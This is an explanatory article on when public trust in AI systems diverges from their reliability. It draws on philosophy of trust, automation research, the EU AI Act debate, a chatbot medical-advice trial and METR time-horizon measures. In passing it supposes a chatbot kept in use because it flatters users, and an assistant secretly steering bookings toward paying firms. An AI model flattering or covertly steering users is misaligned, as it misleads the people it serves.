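# When public acceptance of AI diverges from its actual reliability

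## What do trust, trustworthiness, reliability and acceptance mean?

Public acceptance of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that people use it, tolerate it or approve of it. The system's reliability is how often it does a stated task correctly under stated conditions. Acceptance diverges from reliability when people depend on a system that often errs, or refuse one that does better than what they use instead. Researchers documented both mistakes among pilots, ships' crews and factory operators long before AI came into general use. Philosophers have separately written about when one person should trust another. The two groups use the same terms, but not always with the same meanings.

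### An example: software that reads X-rays

A hospital might use software that flags chest X-rays showing signs of pneumonia. It could ask whether people approve of the software, whether they say they trust it, whether they act on its output, and how often it is right. The answers may differ, and each question requires its own kind of evidence.

Opinion surveys measure approval. In *Trust in AI-Supported Screening in General Practice Among Urban and Rural Citizens* (2026), respondents to the long version of a questionnaire rated their general attitude to medical AI at 3.35 on average, on a scale from 1 (very positive) to 6 (very negative), which is slightly more positive than the midpoint. The researchers asked separately how far respondents trusted a diagnosis by AI and a diagnosis by a physician. Separate questions make sense because a patient may be glad that an understaffed hospital has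 bought the software but still not want a diagnosis to depend on it.

Professionals can show the same split. The radiologists in *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* (2026), a qualitative study, were keen to use AI. They expected it to speed up their work, help train residents and make up for a staff shortage. But they lacked trust in it and said they would always put their own opinion first. Only a record of their decisions would show how often they act on that intention and overrule the software.

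How often the software is right does not depend on anyone's opinion of it. Researchers measure this by comparing its output with diagnoses that they have established by other means. *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, a focus group study, cites figures for a deep learning system that looked for COVID-19 pneumonia in chest X-rays. The system flagged 96% of patients who had the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 64% of those who did not (its specificity).

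### Trust as an attitude, trustworthiness as a property

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The "agent" may be a person or a machine. This is the most common definition in research on trust in AI, according to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025). Trust is a willingness to depend on something and so to risk harm if it fails, which means that someone who would lose nothing from the software's mistakes has no need to trust it.

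Reliance, by contrast, is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to it. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, using a model from the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A radiologist's beliefs about the software's past errors affect trust, and trust makes reliance more likely. But a radiologist who trusts the software may have no time to open it, or may feel confident enough to work without it. Another may distrust it and follow it anyway because the hospital's rules require that. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that a study that records only whether people follow a system's advice does not measure their trust.

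Trustworthiness is a property of the thing that people trust or refuse to trust, though whether it is wholly independent of what people accept is disputed. It is broader than reliability. Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine into performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers made it). Reliability falls under performance. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe a neural network that identifies criminals from facial features such as the curvature of the mouth, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. They are willing to call the network reliable, but they deny that anyone can trust its outputs, because a judge who sentenced people by the shape of their noses would violate their right to due process however good the statistics were.

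Trust depends only loosely on trustworthiness. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, list other influences, including the user's expertise and personality, the surrounding culture, the complexity of the task and the risk the user perceives. Users respond directly to perceived trustworthiness, an impression that may be wrong. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, because they did not know this. For the opposite error, Durán and Pozzi cite the philosopher Miranda Fricker's work on people who disbelieve a truthful speaker out of prejudice about the speaker's race, gender or class.

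The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, by Carolyn McLeod, distinguishes justified trust from well-grounded trust. Trust is justified if it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded if the person trusted is trustworthy. Alemi's patients may well have had justified trust, since people ordinarily have good reason to believe that a practising psychiatrist is qualified, but their trust was not well-grounded. A user of AI can be in the same position, so saying that someone trusts a system too much does not necessarily mean that they were careless.

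### Trusting and merely relying

Most philosophers hold that trust is more than reliance. The best-known statement of this view is Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She gives the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed their trust. People who trust, however, "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Later writers used the possibility of betrayal to distinguish trust from reliance, and most of them, according to *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, ignored Baier's milder possibility of being let down.

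Baier argued that trust differs from mere reliance in counting on the other person's goodwill. Customers who have stopped trusting other shoppers not to poison the food on the shelves may still rely on those shoppers' fear of the security guards. Critics reply that people often trust strangers without presuming any goodwill, and that a confidence trickster relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

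Russell Hardin offered a different account in 2002, in which a trustworthy person wants the relationship to continue and so takes the other party's interests as partly their own. McLeod objects with the case of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. His conduct is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason.

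Katherine Hawley's account of trust does not depend on motives. According to the University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment*, she held that trusting people to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to do it. Distrusting them means believing they have the commitment but not relying on them to meet it. If a man relies on his partner to cook every evening but knows she never committed to it, he has reason to feel disappointed when she stops, but not betrayed. Hawley's account also has counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one from Andrew Kirton, in which a shipwrecked sailor trusts his rescuers to break their commitment to save the officers first and feels betrayed when they keep it.

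None of these accounts transfers easily to software, which on the usual view has no goodwill, no interest in a relationship and no commitments. Durán and Pozzi describe two camps of philosophers. One holds that people can only rely on an AI system, as they rely on a car to start in the morning, and that talk of trusting it is figurative. The other defends some form of trust in AI, though several of its members direct that trust partly or wholly at the people who design the system. The dispute matters less for experiments that use Lee and See's definition, which requires no goodwill and no possibility of betrayal. That definition is close to what philosophers call a risk-assessment view, on which people trust whenever they judge the risk of relying to be low. The philosophers' richer sense of trust applies when people trust the company that sells a system or the regulator that approves it,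 since both make commitments that they can break.

Hawley's account also shows why distrust is more than a lack of trust. Nobody relies on a table to tell the time, but it would be odd to say that anyone distrusts it. Some evidence suggests that this distinction also applies to people's attitudes to AI. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 participants watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate them on a widely used questionnaire. Its designers had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale, but the answers fitted a model with two separate dimensions better. A person who has barely heard of a system may therefore score low on both.

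### Four cases, and the terms misuse and disuse

If one ignores matters of degree, trust and reliability combine in four ways.

| Case | The X-ray software | Match or mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and reliable | Radiologists take its flags seriously, and the flags are usually right | Match |
| Trusted and unreliable | Radiologists take its flags seriously, and the flags are often wrong | Over-trust |
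| Distrusted and reliable | Radiologists disregard its flags, and the flags are usually right | Under-trust |
| Distrusted and unreliable | Radiologists disregard its flags, and the flags are often wrong | Match |

Over-trust means trusting a system more than its trustworthiness justifies, and under-trust means trusting it less. The table uses reliability as a stand-in for trustworthiness, which is reasonable for pneumonia software but would be misleading for the network that picks out criminals by their faces. The table also reduces matters of degree to yes or no. Lee and See plot the level of trust against the system's capability and call the agreement between them calibration.

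The matching behaviours are over-reliance and under-reliance. In older research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call over-reliance "misuse" and neglect or underuse "disuse". Misuse can lead people to stop monitoring automation properly or to make biased decisions. (In current debates about AI, "misuse" more often means using a system to do harm on purpose.) According to Lee and See, over-trust may lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse. As examples of misuse, they cite pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is harder to notice because it seldom causes an accident. In Lee and See's example, operators in paper mills rejected automated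 controllers, and the mills lost some of the benefit of automation.

### Reliability for a task and a setting

"The software is reliable" is incomplete without specifying where the software is used, as the pneumonia figures show. Suppose that sensitivity is 96% and specificity is 64% everywhere, and that a hospital runs the software on 1,000 patients in each of two settings. On a ward where half the patients have the disease, the software flags 480 of the 500 who are ill and 180 of the 500 who are not, so about 73% of its flags are correct. At a screening clinic where 5% have the disease, the same software flags 48 of the 50 who are ill and 342 of the 950 who are not, so only about 12% of its flags are correct. In practice, sensitivity and specificity may also change, for instance with a different scanner or younger patients.

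Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because nobody considered how rare the condition is when setting the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. Doctors at the screening clinic would soon learn that most flags are false. If they assumed the same on the ward, they would disregard warnings that are right almost three times in four.

Trust also needs to be described precisely. Patients trust a physician to prescribe medicine but have no view on the physician's skill with car engines. Lee and See call trust functionally specific when it differs across the parts and modes of a system, and temporally specific when it changes with the conditions that affect performance. A radiologist with specific trust might depend on the software to detect pneumonia, ignore its findings on fractures, and become warier of it after the hospital replaces its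 scanners.

What people would use instead also matters. In the comparison that *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* cites, the radiologists' own sensitivity and specificity ranged between 50% and 73%. The software's specificity of 64% looks poor on its own but is within that range, and its sensitivity of 96% is well above it. Doctors who rejected the software because of its false alarms would need to know whether their own reading of the same X-rays produced fewer.

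Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) observe in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that over-trust exposes people to avoidable harm, while under-trust deprives them of the benefits of a sound system and in medicine can also do harm. A patient with pneumonia may go home untreated because a doctor believed an AI system's wrong all-clear or dismissed its correct warning.

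## Is an AI system trustworthy because people accept it or because it merits reliance?

Philosophers and regulators disagree about what makes an AI system trustworthy. On an acceptance-based view, trustworthiness depends on whether the people concerned accept the system or its risks. On a warrant-based view, a system is trustworthy if there is good reason to rely on it, whether or not anyone does. The two views lead to different conclusions only when people accept a faulty system or reject a sound one.

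Two imaginary hospitals show how people can accept an unreliable AI system and reject a reliable one. The first uses X-ray software that its doctors and patients like. The software misses a third of pneumonia cases, but nobody has checked its accuracy. The second has bought software that finds more cases than its radiologists do and raises fewer false alarms. Patients there refuse to let it read their X-rays because the company that makes it once sold patient records.

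### The case for acceptance

People who bear a risk have a claim to decide whether it is tolerable. Taebi (2016) argues in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* that people have a moral right to know about any risk that others impose on them, and to consent to it. The Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty, gives the public the right to get information and take part in environmental decisions. A surgeon can ask each patient for consent, but a power plant or a city's AI system affects too many people for that. Taebi accepts that giving each person a veto would be unworkable, so acceptance by the community as a whole is the nearest practical substitute for individual consent.

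An engineer may know better than a patient how often the software fails, but that knowledge does not settle whether the benefit is worth the risk. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, cite an argument from political theory that knowing less should not give laypeople less political say. They add that citizens often cannot opt out of a public service and pay for it whether or not they want AI in it. A government that uses AI therefore owes them a justification.

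An error rate also leaves out much that people reasonably care about, such as who suffers the errors and whether anyone can contest a decision. In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) give the example of software that detects skin cancer. In tests, such systems matched and often outperformed human specialists, but some did significantly worse on dark skin. It is also hard to reconstruct how such a system reached a wrong diagnosis, which makes it hard to say who is responsible.

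Public opposition can bring such problems to light. People who live near a proposed facility may oppose it because they would bear the risk while the whole region benefits. Roeser argues in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* that emotions about risk can draw attention to moral aspects that people would otherwise miss. According to Scheer and Sonnberger, people who refuse a technology are fundamentally objecting to the actors behind it. That describes the patients who refuse the accurate X-ray software, and their objection to the company is reasonable.

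Finally, Simion and Kelp (2023) point out in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence* that if neither physicians nor patients trust an AI system's treatment recommendations, they are unlikely to follow them even when the treatment would help. This shows that a system's benefits depend on acceptance, but not that its trustworthiness does, just as a medicine can be good even if nobody takes it. The argument for tying trustworthiness to acceptance is stronger for public institutions. Laux and colleagues note that citizens who lose trust in an institution may support it less and comply with it less, which makes it perform worse. Acceptance is therefore part of what makes a public service work.

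### Acceptance as a fact, acceptability as a judgement

Taebi uses "social acceptance" to mean that a community accepts or merely tolerates a new technology. Judging whether a technology is ethically acceptable requires reflecting on the moral issues it raises. Surveys can establish that people accept a technology, but showing that they should requires an argument. Taebi takes up van de Poel's warning, in *A Coherentist View on the Relation Between Social Acceptance and Moral Acceptability* (2016), about "the danger of equating acceptance with acceptability." One sign of this confusion is a proposal to use marketing methods to help new technologies succeed. Taebi objects that this replaces asking why people reject a technology with asking how to make them accept it.

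A case from Louisiana shows how acceptance can mislead. A company asked communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and they did. It did not tell them that the plant would enrich uranium, which carries a radiation risk, or give them a quantitative estimate of the danger. It also consulted communities some distance away and ignored those closest to the proposed sites. The patients who like the faulty X-ray software are similarly uninformed, since nobody has told them about the missed cases.

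Some problems would remain even if people were fully informed. A community may accept a risk because the compensation amounts to a bribe, or because its poorer members had no real chance to take part in the decision. Future generations cannot accept or reject the risk at all. Taebi's main example is a nuclear waste repository shared by several countries. Sharing would let them choose safer rock formations and reduce the number of dangerous sites, which would benefit people in the distant future. But a poor country might volunteer as host only because it needs the money. If host countries' acceptance were the sole test, waste could regularly flow from rich countries to poor ones.

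A defender of the acceptance-based conception can reply that acceptance counts only if it is informed, comes from the right people and follows a fair procedure. This improves the view considerably but may not be enough. *Beyond social acceptance in wicked problems*, a study of three projects that recycled water for drinking, concludes that even an ideal strategy for public participation does not ensure ethical acceptability. The reply also relies on standards that acceptance itself does not supply. To tell the patients what they are accepting, someone must first find out how often the software misses pneumonia, which is the same evidence a defender of the warrant-based conception would start from.

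Taebi is just as critical of ethicists who judge a technology without consulting anyone who will live with it. They miss those people's local knowledge and overlook the variety of their values. He proposes combining public opinion and ethical analysis through "wide reflective equilibrium", a method from the philosopher John Rawls. It involves adjusting judgements about particular cases, mid-level principles and broad moral theories until they fit together. Rawls's method originally described the thinking of one person at one time, so it would have to be adapted for a divided public.

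### Who judged acceptability under the AI Act proposal?

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act raised the question of whose judgement of acceptability should count. The Commission wanted to limit AI's risks and promote its use, and it saw lack of trust as a main obstacle to wider use. Laux and colleagues read the proposal as equating trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal banned practices whose risks were "unacceptable" and required any remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable". It also required high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment before going on the market, to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness".

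AI developers would have made most of these judgements themselves, on the grounds that they had more expertise than a public authority. For many high-risk systems, they could choose between internal checks and an outside auditor. In practice, "acceptable" often meant acceptable to a company that wanted to sell the system. The public or an independent tester might have judged differently.

Laux and colleagues call this approach largely paternalistic. The proposal defined roles for providers, users and distributors but none for the people an AI system makes decisions about. They also object to sorting systems into trustworthy and untrustworthy before sale. In their view, developers and the institutions that use AI have to establish trustworthiness over time, through repeated checks, communication and accountability.

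They also object that people may trust something less or more than its official label suggests they should. Groups that have suffered discrimination may have good reason to doubt credentials that everyone else accepts. In other cases, people may be reassured too easily. Laux and colleagues describe a Japanese experiment by Naomi Aoki on AI that helps to write care plans for nursing-care users. More respondents trusted an AI-assisted plan over one made without AI when they were told that a human was still involved in the decision. A company could exploit this reaction by appointing a human overseer who has little or no effect on the outcome. Honest disclosure can reduce trust. The United Kingdom's requirement for annual reports on the use of animals in laboratories seems to have increased public mistrust of scientists.

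Since laypeople cannot assess most of the evidence themselves, Laux and colleagues want impartial intermediaries to do so. They doubted that the proposal would provide such intermediaries, because the outside auditors would have charged fees and developers seemed free to choose among them, which would have given auditors a reason to please developers.

The critique applies to the proposed AI Act, which the European Union has since amended and passed. It is strongest where the proposal gave developers discretion, because other requirements were mandatory. The evidence about public reactions is thin. Laux and colleagues began with 541 papers on trust and AI in the public sector, and only nine empirical studies met their criteria. None of the nine had participants from the European Union. It is also unclear whether trust in regulators leads people to accept a risk or whether a favourable attitude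 to a technology produces both. If trust in regulators comes first, people would have to trust the Act before it could lead them to trust AI.

### Warranted trust

A warrant-based conception needs an account of how people's trust should relate to a system's merits. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, build theirs on the idea of a contract, by which they mean any behaviour that people expect of a system. A contract may concern correct diagnoses, privacy or equal treatment of different races. It covers a particular context of use, and Jacovi and colleagues insist that anyone who discusses trust in AI should state it. They then define three terms:

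- **Trustworthiness:** an AI model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining that contract.
- **Trust:** a person trusts the model to keep the contract if they perceive it as trustworthy in that respect and accept vulnerability to its actions. Someone who perceives no risk does not trust it.
- **Warranted trust:** a person's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. This holds if it is possible in theory to change the model's ability to keep the contract and thereby change the person's trust.

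Suppose doctors trust a diagnostic program because of its polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often occur together because a large budget tends to produce both, but neither causes the other. If someone secretly made the model worse and left the interface alone, the doctors would trust it as much as before. Their trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent. They come to no harm as long as it stays excellent, but they would have no protection if it got worse.

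This adds to McLeod's distinction between justified and well-grounded trust. The patients of Zholia Alemi, the unqualified psychiatrist, probably had justified trust in someone who did not deserve it. The doctors' trust is well-grounded because the program deserves it, but their trust is not based on what makes the program trustworthy. Distrust can likewise be warranted if a person distrusts a system because it cannot keep the contract. Jacovi and colleagues regard warranted distrust as a good outcome, since people can then use a system despite its flaws.

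Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on access to the patterns that distinguish its correct answers from its mistakes. They imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions about loan applicants correctly half the time, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation shows that the model is right more often about some groups of applicants than others, a loan officer can anticipate when it is likely to be right, even though the model itself has not improved.

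Taken literally, the definition of warranted trust is too broad, because almost all trust would respond to some possible change. Almost anyone, for example, would stop trusting X-ray software that flagged every patient. The definition works better as a matter of degree, and Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring how much people's trust changes when researchers alter the model. A patient who never sees the software's results can still have warranted trust through an expert. If the patient trusts the software because the hospital tests it, and the hospital would withdraw it if it failed, the patient's trust depends indirectly on how well the software works.

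### Good reasons to rely on a system

One way to justify relying on an AI system is to understand how it works, but Durán and Pozzi see a difficulty. Many systems are too complex for anyone to inspect completely, so researchers use a second, simpler program to explain the first. That program may also be biased or leave out something important, and checking it may require a third. At some point the researchers have to accept an explanation they have not checked in the same way.

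Computational reliabilism avoids this regress. Durán and Formanek developed it in 2018 for computer simulations, and Durán and others later applied it to medical AI. On this theory, people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the process that produced it is reliable, even if nobody can see how it works. Durán and Pozzi define a reliable algorithm as one that yields outputs of scientific value more often than not. They describe three kinds of evidence for reliability. Technical evidence includes data quality and tests of accuracy and robustness. Scientific evidence concerns how well the algorithm incorporates established theories and knowledge. Social evidence comes from debate in which scientists and others examine the outputs before accepting them.

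Durán and Pozzi give an example of such debate. The company BenevolentAI used machine learning to identify baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team that had used the system agreed to be cautious about recommending it for them. A warrant-based account can count acceptance in this case as evidence of trustworthiness, unlike the popularity of the faulty X-ray software, because people who were able to find mistakes had looked for them.

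Computational reliabilism has weaknesses of its own. A cancer detector that is reliable overall may still miss one patient's cancer, and it is unclear whether doctors should keep relying on it afterwards. Researchers also seldom have all the relevant evidence, so a few favourable indicators can have too much influence, which Durán and Pozzi call "the tyranny of the few". Being right "more often than not" is also a low standard for medicine, because software that misses a third of pneumonia cases may still classify most X-rays correctly.

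An AI assistant that plans and carries out tasks for a user needs more than reliable output to merit trust. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) argues that trust in such an assistant is justified only if it is both competent and aligned with the user's values and interests. Its developers must also be competent, and must have the motives and commitments to build an assistant that serves its users. In one of the paper's examples, a user thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit the user's tastes, but its designers have made it favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. The user's trust is misplaced even if every booking goes through without error.

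Users can seldom see a developer's motives. Manzini and colleagues, who all work at Google or its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, therefore ask for evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside oversight. In their view, the assistant's actual trustworthiness is what ultimately matters, but users have to act on the evidence they have. The researchers also warn that distrust of a sound assistant could widen existing inequalities if it is concentrated among older people or among groups that earlier technologies have harmed.

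Simion and Kelp argue that an AI system is trustworthy to the degree that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come with its function. They think this unites the long lists of properties, such as fairness and explainability, that governments and companies say trustworthy AI must have. A system's function may come from its designers' intentions or from the history of systems of its kind, if doing something useful in the past helps explain why such systems still exist. A heart has the function of pumping blood for the same sort of historical reason.

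An AI system's design can conflict with its historical function, which is the reason systems of its kind exist. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer detector designed so that it cannot recognise simple tumours. It works as its designers planned, but cancer detectors exist because they find tumours. This function overrides the design, so the detector is less trustworthy than a normal one. The account also explains why requirements vary between systems. Credit-scoring software should explain its decisions, because people need to know how to improve their scores, but a diagnostic system may not need to explain itself to patients, who might gain little understanding.

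The appeal to history creates two difficulties. First, a new kind of system has no history, so only its designers' intentions could show that its design is bad. Second, if a chatbot stays in use because it flatters its users, flattery may be part of its historical function. Simion and Kelp can reply that the function must have benefited people, but they would need a separate account of what counts as a benefit. Without one, popularity could determine what a system is for, and acceptance would again partly determine whether it is trustworthy.

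### Verdicts on the two hospitals

The views give different verdicts on the two X-ray programs.

| View | Popular software that misses a third of cases | Accurate software that patients reject |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance as a fact | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy |
| Informed acceptance | Untrustworthy if people would reject it on learning of the missed cases | Untrustworthy as long as informed patients reject it |
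| Warranted trust in a contract | Untrustworthy for finding pneumonia, so trust in it is unwarranted | Trustworthy for finding pneumonia, but perhaps not for protecting privacy |
| Computational reliabilism | No justification for relying on it, because nobody has tested it | Reliable if tests and expert scrutiny support it |
| Competence plus alignment | Fails on competence | Competent, but the company's record casts doubt on its alignment |
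| Function-based | Untrustworthy, because it performs its function badly | Trustworthy as a detector of pneumonia |

Only the view that treats acceptance as a fact approves of the popular software without reservation. People might still accept the software after learning of the missed cases, and they could be right to. In a town with no radiologist, software that finds two thirds of cases may be much better than nothing. Patients would then have good reason to rely on its positive findings but not on its all-clears. Their informed acceptance would be a sensible response to that reason but would not create it.

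The accurate software is harder to judge, because the verdict depends on why patients reject it. If the company behind it has sold patient records, it may do so again, so patients may well be right to distrust the company. They may still believe every diagnosis the software gives, so their refusal does not show that they underestimate its accuracy. But suppose they reject the software because a politician they dislike has praised it. That reason has no bearing on accuracy, privacy or anything else they could expect from the software. On both acceptance-based views, the software would still be untrustworthy. That is hard to believe, because a change in the politician's opinion could then make it trustworthy overnight.

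### Can people trust AI at all?

Some philosophers think it makes no sense to call an AI system trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, who served on the expert group behind the European Union's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI, called the idea "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti and colleagues set out the usual argument, which is that trustworthiness requires motives, goodwill or moral obligations, and AI systems have none. On this view, AI systems cannot be untrustworthy either.

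Other critics think talk of trusting AI does harm. Joanna Bryson argues that companies could use it to shift blame from themselves to their products. Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt fear that it could weaken patients' moral trust in their doctors. Mark Ryan would replace the term "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

Georg Starke and colleagues reply that AI systems have enough agency to be trusted. They compare the systems with the Berlin key, which people cannot remove from the lock without locking the door. They argue that the key is an agent in a very weak sense because it helps control what people do, and that an AI system is too. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency is enough for a system to bear responsibility, which the critics say AI systems lack.

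Andrea Ferrario and colleagues define trust in a way that does not require the trusted thing to have agency. A doctor who starts using an AI system monitors its results and updates her beliefs about it. When she continues to rely on it without monitoring it, they say, she trusts it. But it is hard to explain why a lack of monitoring turns reliance into trust. People rely on light bulbs without monitoring them, and few would say they trust the bulbs in any moral sense.

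Philip Nickel holds that doctors trust an AI system when they give it some of their own authority and expect it to work as it should. Its makers have the duty to meet that expectation. Margit Sutrop goes further and says that people trust only the makers. This answers Bryson's worry about blame. But some systems keep learning, and their makers cannot foresee everything they will do, so it is not always clear who has let the user down.

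Simion and Kelp deny that trustworthiness requires motives. People can sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy even if they know it has no goodwill. Manzini and colleagues concede that AI systems lack the inner states that many philosophers associate with trust. They still defend using the word "trust" because people are vulnerable to systems whose behaviour is uncertain, and because some users experience their relationship with AI as one of trust even though they know it is a machine. These experiences show that people have an attitude like trust, but not that the attitude is appropriate.

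Zanotti and colleagues suggest that trust in people and trust in AI are separate concepts with a shared core. In both cases, someone vulnerable depends on another party under risk and wants more than reliable performance. The additional element may be goodwill or moral obligation when trusting people, and is fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy when trusting AI. Zanotti and colleagues therefore object to speaking only of reliable AI, because accuracy and robustness fall under just one of the seven requirements in the 2019 guidelines and the other six would be easy to overlook.

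Even if the critics are right about the word "trust", people still have to judge whether a system merits reliance. A hospital has to decide whether to use the X-ray software, and it can base that decision on privacy and fairness as well as accuracy.

### What a combined view would require

Acceptance and evidence of reliability could each settle a different part of the question. The people who would bear the risks could help decide what the system must do, which errors are tolerable and what recourse there should be. Tests and other evidence would then show whether the system met those terms. Patients and doctors might decide, for instance, how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed case of pneumonia. Testing would show whether the system stayed within that limit, however popular it was, but not whether the limit was fair to patients.

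The account in Purves, Sturm and Madock's *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* could support such a view. It treats an AI system as part of the institution that uses it, and covers only decisions about whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a burden. A trustworthy system must be competent at its task and responsive to the morally relevant facts, and there must be public evidence of both. This evidence would let people base their trust on merit, but few could evaluate it alone, so they would also need the impartial intermediaries that Laux and colleagues call for. The checks would have to continue after the system came into use, because both the system and people's reasonable expectations may change.

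A view that combines acceptance and merit would have to limit what public acceptance can decide. Laux and colleagues report a study by Ryan Kennedy and colleagues of attitudes to algorithms that predict whether offenders will reoffend. Respondents were more troubled when an algorithm failed to predict a crime than when it wrongly predicted one. Many criminal justice systems have the opposite priority, treating the punishment of an innocent person as worse than the release of a guilty one. The majority's preference would put most of the risk on the people the algorithm assesses, whose rights should not depend on what the majority prefers.

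An account of trustworthiness would also have to let people refuse systems that merit reliance. Manzini and colleagues use "justified trust" to mean that a person has good reason to trust something but no obligation to do so. Patients who reject accurate software because a politician praised it are wrong to think it untrustworthy, but they are still free to ask a radiologist to read their X-rays.

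## How can trust be compared with reliability?

Anyone who says that people trust an AI system too much is comparing their trust with the system's reliability. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliability with a test. The results are in different units, so nobody can tell whether a trust score of 5 out of 7 is too high for a system that is right 85% of the time. The test may also poorly predict how well the system works for its users.

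### Benchmark scores and performance in use

Developers often report reliability as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary people benefit from that knowledge. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday symptoms and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to get help from one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, as a control group, from any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine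 or went straight to a trusted website.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people who used the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

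Users often left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also left out information, mentioning a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. Users then had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. The conditions in users' final answers were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7%.

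Tests without real users did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also had an LLM play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users did, and they did poorly on different scenarios.

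The participants imagined their symptoms, and the models date from 2024, so the percentages do not describe current chatbots. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Strong test results can still overstate how useful a current model is at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. The two models in the title lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

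The right measure of a system's reliability depends on who needs it. A health service considering offering a chatbot to the public needs to know how well people do with it compared with what they would use otherwise. A user looking at a list of possible conditions needs to know how often such suggestions are right when someone like them has described the symptoms. The 94.9% figure does not measure either of these.

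### How the required success rate changes the answer

A system can be reliable enough for one purpose and not for another, even on the same task. A measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how much the required success rate matters. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. This horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

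A 50% horizon is the task length at which a model is as likely to fail as to succeed, and few people would depend on a colleague who failed that often. The horizon is much shorter at higher success rates. For OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from 2025, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Extrapolating the same curve would put the horizon at about four minutes for 95% success and about half a minute for 99%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

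The curve may also be less smooth than this. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a human 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error in them as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but change their growth rate much less.

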